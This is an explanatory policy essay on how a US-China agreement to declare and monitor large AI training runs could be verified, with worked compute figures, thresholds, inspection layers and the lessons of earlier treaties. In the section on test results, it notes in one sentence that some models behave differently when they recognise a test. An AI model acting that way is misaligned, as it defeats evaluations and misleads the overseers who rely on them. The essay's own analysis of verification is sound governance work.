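Suppose the United States and China agreed to declare in advance every AI training run above a set amount of computation, and to let each other monitor those runs. Daley uses this rule as a test case in his commentary on verifying limits on AI. The rule would not stop either country from building more powerful models, but it would give each some warning of what the other was building. So far the two governments have agreed to much less. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that their AI dialogue and incident channel have no means of verification.

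Some doubt that arms control suits AI at all. NIPP (2026), an American think tank, calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. It describes AI as a general-purpose capability, with states competing over the inputs: computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. Daley's rule avoids part of this objection because it measures one of those inputs and caps nothing. But the same chips are also widely used for ordinary commercial work, so finding them does not establish a violation.

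### What inspectors could observe

A large training run occupies thousands of specialised chips for months, in buildings with heavy cooling and a large power supply. It produces workload records, such as logs and saved copies of the model, and it needs skilled staff. Inspectors could examine any of these.

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit format. A real training run might get 400 trillion useful operations out of it, or 4 × 10¹⁴. In 90 days, 10,000 such chips would perform

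$$10{,}000\times(4\times10^{14})\times(90\times86{,}400)\approx3.1\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists four claims that inspectors would have to confirm. To check a state's declarations, they would confirm that its models came from the training it described and that its models, data and code have the properties the rules require. To check for undeclared activity, they would confirm that known data centres did only the declared work and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheating state would choose whichever claim is easiest to fake, so thorough checks on three would not make up for a weak check on the fourth.

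### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to check these claims, which they call layers. Three rely on hardware and three on people.

Security features inside the chips are the first layer of verification. Some chips can already block software that lacks an approved digital signature and run a program in a sealed-off area that even the machine's owner cannot read. Inspectors could use these features to make each chip keep a trustworthy log of its work. These logs would give inspectors the fullest view of what the chips did, but inspectors would have to trust the chips, and a supplier might have built in a back door.

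A network tap is a separate device that copies the data passing between chips. Inspectors would compare this data with the workload the developer declared. Both governments could examine the device before installation, so neither would have to trust the chip's maker.

The third layer combines sensors, such as power meters, with rerunning parts of the training. A developer saves copies of a model during training. Inspectors could pick one at random, repeat the next stretch of training on chips that both sides had secured, and check whether the result matched the next saved copy. They could also estimate the site's total computing from the power readings, and the declared work would have to add up to that total.

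This works like the accounting for nuclear material and has the same weakness. Suppose the site with 10,000 chips runs at full load for 90 days and its owner declares 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The declaration omits about a third of the site's work, and inspectors should notice. But if they can estimate the total only to within 5 percent, the owner could leave out about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and inspectors couldn't distinguish the omission from measurement error.

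The other layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence, including satellites and other national technical means. These layers need little new technology. The table shows the state of each layer as of July 2025, as assessed by Baker and colleagues.

| Layer | What is available | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Some versions are already common | A way to confirm that a chip matches its published design. Insecure chips may need replacing |
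| Network taps | Designs that could be fitted to existing chips | Suitable devices, and software to match traffic to a declared workload |
| Sensors and repeated calculations | Methods in research papers | Tests for data and code that someone has designed to fool a repeat, and tamper-proof enclosures |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to use, with precedents | Evidence that they work against a small, loyal team |
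| Interviews | Ready to use, with precedents | A reliable way to detect lies |
| National intelligence | Already operating | A way for third parties to check the findings |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but expect that states could get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. A treaty signed soon would therefore depend mostly on people and intelligence services.

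Other researchers propose similar measures. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, includes most of these layers and adds chip factory inspections and chips that need a licence to keep working, according to a comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) group the options into verification based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure. They too say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing. Chinese and Western researchers wrote the paper together, and a method that both sides helped to develop may be easier for both to accept.

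### A secret cluster smaller than the error

Taps and meters can only measure chips that inspectors have found. Suppose a country registers one million AI chips, and the count is uncertain by 2 percent, or 20,000 chips, because some chips are in transit, some are broken and some records are wrong. A secret cluster of 10,000 chips would fall within that uncertainty, so the total on the register could look right even if the cluster existed.

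The seriousness of such a gap depends on the threshold. The strictest detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that believes artificial superintelligence could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would start monitoring at 10²² FLOP, ban training above 10²⁴, and ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Current laws have higher thresholds and do not ban anything at those levels. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which it presumes pose systemic risk, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies above 10²⁶.

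| Threshold | FLOP | Time for 10,000 H100-equivalents | Time for 16 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, monitoring | 10²² | 42 minutes | 18 days |
| Draft treaty, ban | 10²⁴ | 3 days | 5 years |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 29 days | 50 years |
| California's law | 10²⁶ | 9½ months | 500 years |

In 90 days the secret cluster would exceed the European threshold three times over and the draft treaty's ban about thirty times over, but it would reach less than a third of the Californian threshold. (Scher and colleagues put the time for 16 chips to reach 10²² FLOP at about a week, which assumes that the chips run at full speed.)

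A state would need only about 320 chips to exceed the draft treaty's training threshold within 90 days. Twenty clusters of 16 chips would be enough if their owner could make them work together efficiently. The draft forbids linking small clusters like this, but inspectors would have to detect the link. Two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take about 320,000 chips in the same period. A higher threshold is therefore much easier to verify, but it permits more powerful models.

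A register can be better than a simple count. The draft treaty requires serial numbers where they exist, so inspectors could look for a particular missing chip. It also counts broken chips as working until someone certifies their destruction. This rule would spare an honest state the problem Iraq had in 2003, when it could not prove that it had destroyed its old weapons. But the register would start incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates from Epoch AI, a research group, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace many of the others too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips each, although nobody has shown that any of those chips are in secret facilities.

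### How small a data centre can hide

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and must shed that much heat. It could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but few buildings of that size have the cooling towers or large chillers it would need, and a satellite can photograph this equipment. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. With 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container.

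Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can still find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. The figure depends on a single open analysis by Joshua Clymer, who trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are too few to establish a firm limit, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

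Electricity records have similar limits. Data centres use power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. American officials identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some of which use far more than 10 megawatts. Inspectors who visited every site with a steady 10-megawatt load would have many false alarms.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the facility. A government could put its chips in an existing factory or underground, or connect them to a military power supply. Researchers have hardly studied such concealment, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can therefore rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Of the tasks they examine, finding hidden capacity is the most likely to become infeasible as thresholds fall, but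 existing proposals concentrate on monitoring known chips.

New chips are easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would only have to search for hidden chips made before the treaty, which would still be a large task but would not keep growing.

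### Research that needs only eight chips

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computation, so research can undermine a fixed threshold. The draft treaty therefore also restricts some AI research, which goes well beyond Daley's rule and is much harder to verify. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites Peter Barnett's finding that developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

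He therefore turns to people, listing whistleblowers, interviews and resident auditors among 28 mechanisms that might help. Each has precedents. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. An American programme for reporting financial fraud pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar programme for AI might also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

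Large secret projects are much more likely than small ones to be reported by a whistleblower. Suppose that each person on a project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it within a year is 87 percent with 200 people and 18 percent with 20. The real odds would also depend on how the government chose its staff and what it did to people who talked.

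Inspectors may have another chance to detect a secret research team when it tries to use what it has discovered. Some ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the team would want to test its methods on a large cluster. If inspectors reviewed the code for every large training run, they might notice an unfamiliar method. The draft treaty goes further and allows runs above 10²² FLOP to use only approved techniques. But neither measure would catch a state that also had a large secret cluster.

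Restrictions on research would be worrying even if inspectors could enforce them. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse these powers to suppress legitimate research or persecute political opponents. He also expects AI systems to do much of the research by the time any treaty comes into force. If they do, a secret project will need fewer people, which will make whistleblowers and interviews less useful.

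### Design choices that earlier treaties suggest

The table applies the failures and successes of other agreements to Daley's rule.

| Earlier experience | Design choice | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq enriched uranium in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter | Short-notice access to undeclared sites, and tracking of chips from the factory | Inspectors need some idea of where to look |
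| Air samples revealed CFC-11 production that no government had reported | Power meters and network taps outside the developer's control | A meter shows how hard chips are working, not what they are doing |
| Auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly when factories did not choose or pay them | A jointly funded inspectorate, with the developer having no say in who inspects it | A rival's inspectors have their own reasons to find fault |
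| American air was cleaner on days when officials had announced that they would measure it | Random choice of sites, dates and stretches of training to repeat | Visas and travel can give advance notice |
| Japan used a research exemption to keep whaling | Limits that cover every stage of training and any group of linked runs | Developers may find new methods that the text does not cover |
| The Security Council was too divided to act on Syria's false declaration | Breaches and penalties that the parties agree on in advance | Nobody can force a great power to accept a penalty |

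Under the draft treaty, states update their chip registers at least every 90 days, and the secret training run in the example also takes 90 days. A state could start the run just after one update and finish around when the next is due. To catch the run before it ended, inspectors would need continuous measurements or frequent surprise visits. Daley points out that if a run is detected only after the state has trained and copied the model, other states learn about it but get no warning.

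The draft treaty guards more carefully against evasion. A developer facing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP might use most of it for initial training and call the next stage a separate project. The draft therefore counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training, and sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of finished models. It also stops developers from using less precise arithmetic to make a run look smaller. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body can change outdated limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

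That council starts with two members, the United States and China. It approves short-notice inspections and decides by consensus. On its own, this rule would let either country block an inspection of its own sites, much as Russia protected Syria in the Security Council. The draft also requires inspectors from both countries to approve every training run above 10²² FLOP. This makes the inspectors independent of the developer, but it lets each country delay the other's commercial projects. It might be better to let short-notice inspections go ahead unless a large majority of members objects, with no vote for the country under inspection.

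Daley suggests that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on escalating penalties, such as tighter inspections followed by a loss of market access. Small penalties are easier to impose than large ones, so a government might use them. But they might not deter a state that expected a decisive advantage from cheating.

### Where the comparison with nuclear material fails

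Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in full, which is impossible with plutonium. Inspectors who watch a state delete an illegally trained model therefore learn nothing about other copies, and the state might have sent one abroad the day before. Destroying chips is better evidence of compliance because it reduces what the state can train in future, but it doesn't remove models the state has already trained.

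The amount of material needed for a violation is also much less stable for AI than for nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency can keep using 8 kg of plutonium as its threshold because physics sets the amount that a bomb needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, work that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and fewer than 16 in six. Progress could also slow down or jump. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone reduced the computation required by a factor of seven.

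Lowering the threshold every year would keep up with this trend only until the smallest relevant cluster was too small to find. A treaty on training runs may therefore provide only a temporary limit.

A successful violator might also gain a lasting advantage. A country that secretly builds one nuclear bomb still faces rivals with many. If the first country to develop a much more capable AI could use it to stay ahead, or to disable its rivals' weapons, later penalties might have no effect. As in the inspection game, imperfect inspections, however frequent, cannot deter a state if the penalty is too small compared with the gain. Daley adds that a leading country that expected a lasting monopoly would have no reason to join, because the treaty would warn its rivals.

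Nobody knows whether such an advantage is possible, but the treaty's prospects depend on whether governments believe it is. If they expect rivals to catch up within months, as they often have so far, an exchange of warnings could benefit both sides. If they think the winner will take everything, better inspection technology is unlikely to change their minds.

### Test results as a signal of compliance

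A treaty could also require governments to test their models for dangerous abilities and share the results. A good result would be another sign of compliance, but inspectors would need to know how much it proved. The 1980s treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which had the same first stage. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026). It notes that a model's weights give no comparable outward sign of whether the model would escalate a conflict or disobey an order.

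A test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may not have found the right instructions. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Volkswagen's cars did in the laboratory. Inspectors also need to know that they tested the model the government is using. They therefore have to settle the first claim in Baker and colleagues' framework, that a model came from the training described, before they can rely much on a test score.

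Tests may be more useful for raising suspicion than for confirming compliance. Suppose a state declares no large training runs for a year and then releases a model far better than its last one. Scher suggests treating such an unexplained gain as a reason to investigate. The gain could come from a secret run or from a permitted improvement in how the model uses tools. Tests also would not reveal a model that the state never released or showed to inspectors.

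### Chips that can run models but not train them

Some of the difficulty would disappear if most chips could not train large models. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange corrections to its weights, which requires very fast connections. Running a finished model (inference) takes fewer chips and much less communication between them. A manufacturer could therefore limit the connections between chips, or build in a lock that blocks training. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include limits on connection speed.

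A less drastic version would leave the chips able to train but give their owners a way to prove that they had not been used for training. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists this among its goals for verification. Scher and colleagues also want tamper-resistant mechanisms in chips to distinguish training from inference, so that inspectors could visit less often. With either version, a country could buy chips for hospitals or businesses without causing as much alarm.

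Such chips would not fully solve the problem, even if every manufacturer agreed to make them. Millions of chips without the restriction are already in use. A government that owns a restricted chip can take it apart and try to defeat the lock, and Scher notes that similar locks on films and music have a poor record. Researchers are also developing ways to train over slow connections, which would make a limit on connection speed less effective.

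Inference can also make AI more capable. Some models give better answers without new training when they spend more computation on a problem. AI systems that carry out research also use inference, so many inference-only chips together could help design the next model. Such chips would make it easier to verify compliance with Daley's rule than to verify that the rule serves its purpose, which is to warn rivals of dangerous new capabilities.

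### Whether more assurance means fewer secrets

Daley's main argument starts from the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, in which the access that reassures a rival also exposes secrets. To confirm that a training run stayed below a threshold, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how the chips are connected and when they are in use. Inspectors could also learn from this how quickly a country can gather computing power for a war, which sites do military work and how a leading company trains its models.

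Daley thinks AI makes the problem worse because it helps inspectors draw such conclusions. An analyst could combine harmless-looking compliance reports with satellite images, job advertisements and power records, and return to the same data years later with better tools. The inspected government fears this and provides less information. Its rival then has more doubt about compliance, and opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand more access. These demands make the inspected government more afraid of spying, so it provides even less. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

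The most promising reply is to give inspectors an answer without the underlying information. Baker and colleagues suggest analysing sensitive records on computers that both sides have secured, so that inspectors learn only whether the records match the declaration. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof can similarly show that a statement is true without revealing why. Daley uses the term "filterability" for the general requirement that the inspected side should be able to confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but notes that nobody has shown the approach would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state.

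These methods could help a great deal with declared runs, where inspectors have a specific claim to check, but less with undeclared sites. Nobody can provide a cryptographic proof about a data centre while denying that it exists, and searching a suspicious building exposes its contents to inspectors. Even simple answers leak some information over time, since a year of reports that a site is complying may show how often a company trains new models.

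The cycle Daley describes is a danger, but governments can break it. The United States and the Soviet Union broke a similar cycle in 1987 when they settled for limited inspections of missile production. They could do so partly because they accepted some remaining uncertainty. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, likewise argues that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. Daley thinks joint tests could keep governments from inventing new technical objections whenever an agreement seems close.

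Scientists from several countries spent two decades developing and testing methods that the nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring system later used. They began long before governments were ready to sign, and Panda similarly recommends doing the technical work on AI now, even if a political opportunity seems unlikely. Daley doubts that there are two decades to do this work for AI. He proposes short rounds of tests to find out what each method detects, what confidential information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. These tests could begin unofficially or separately in each country.
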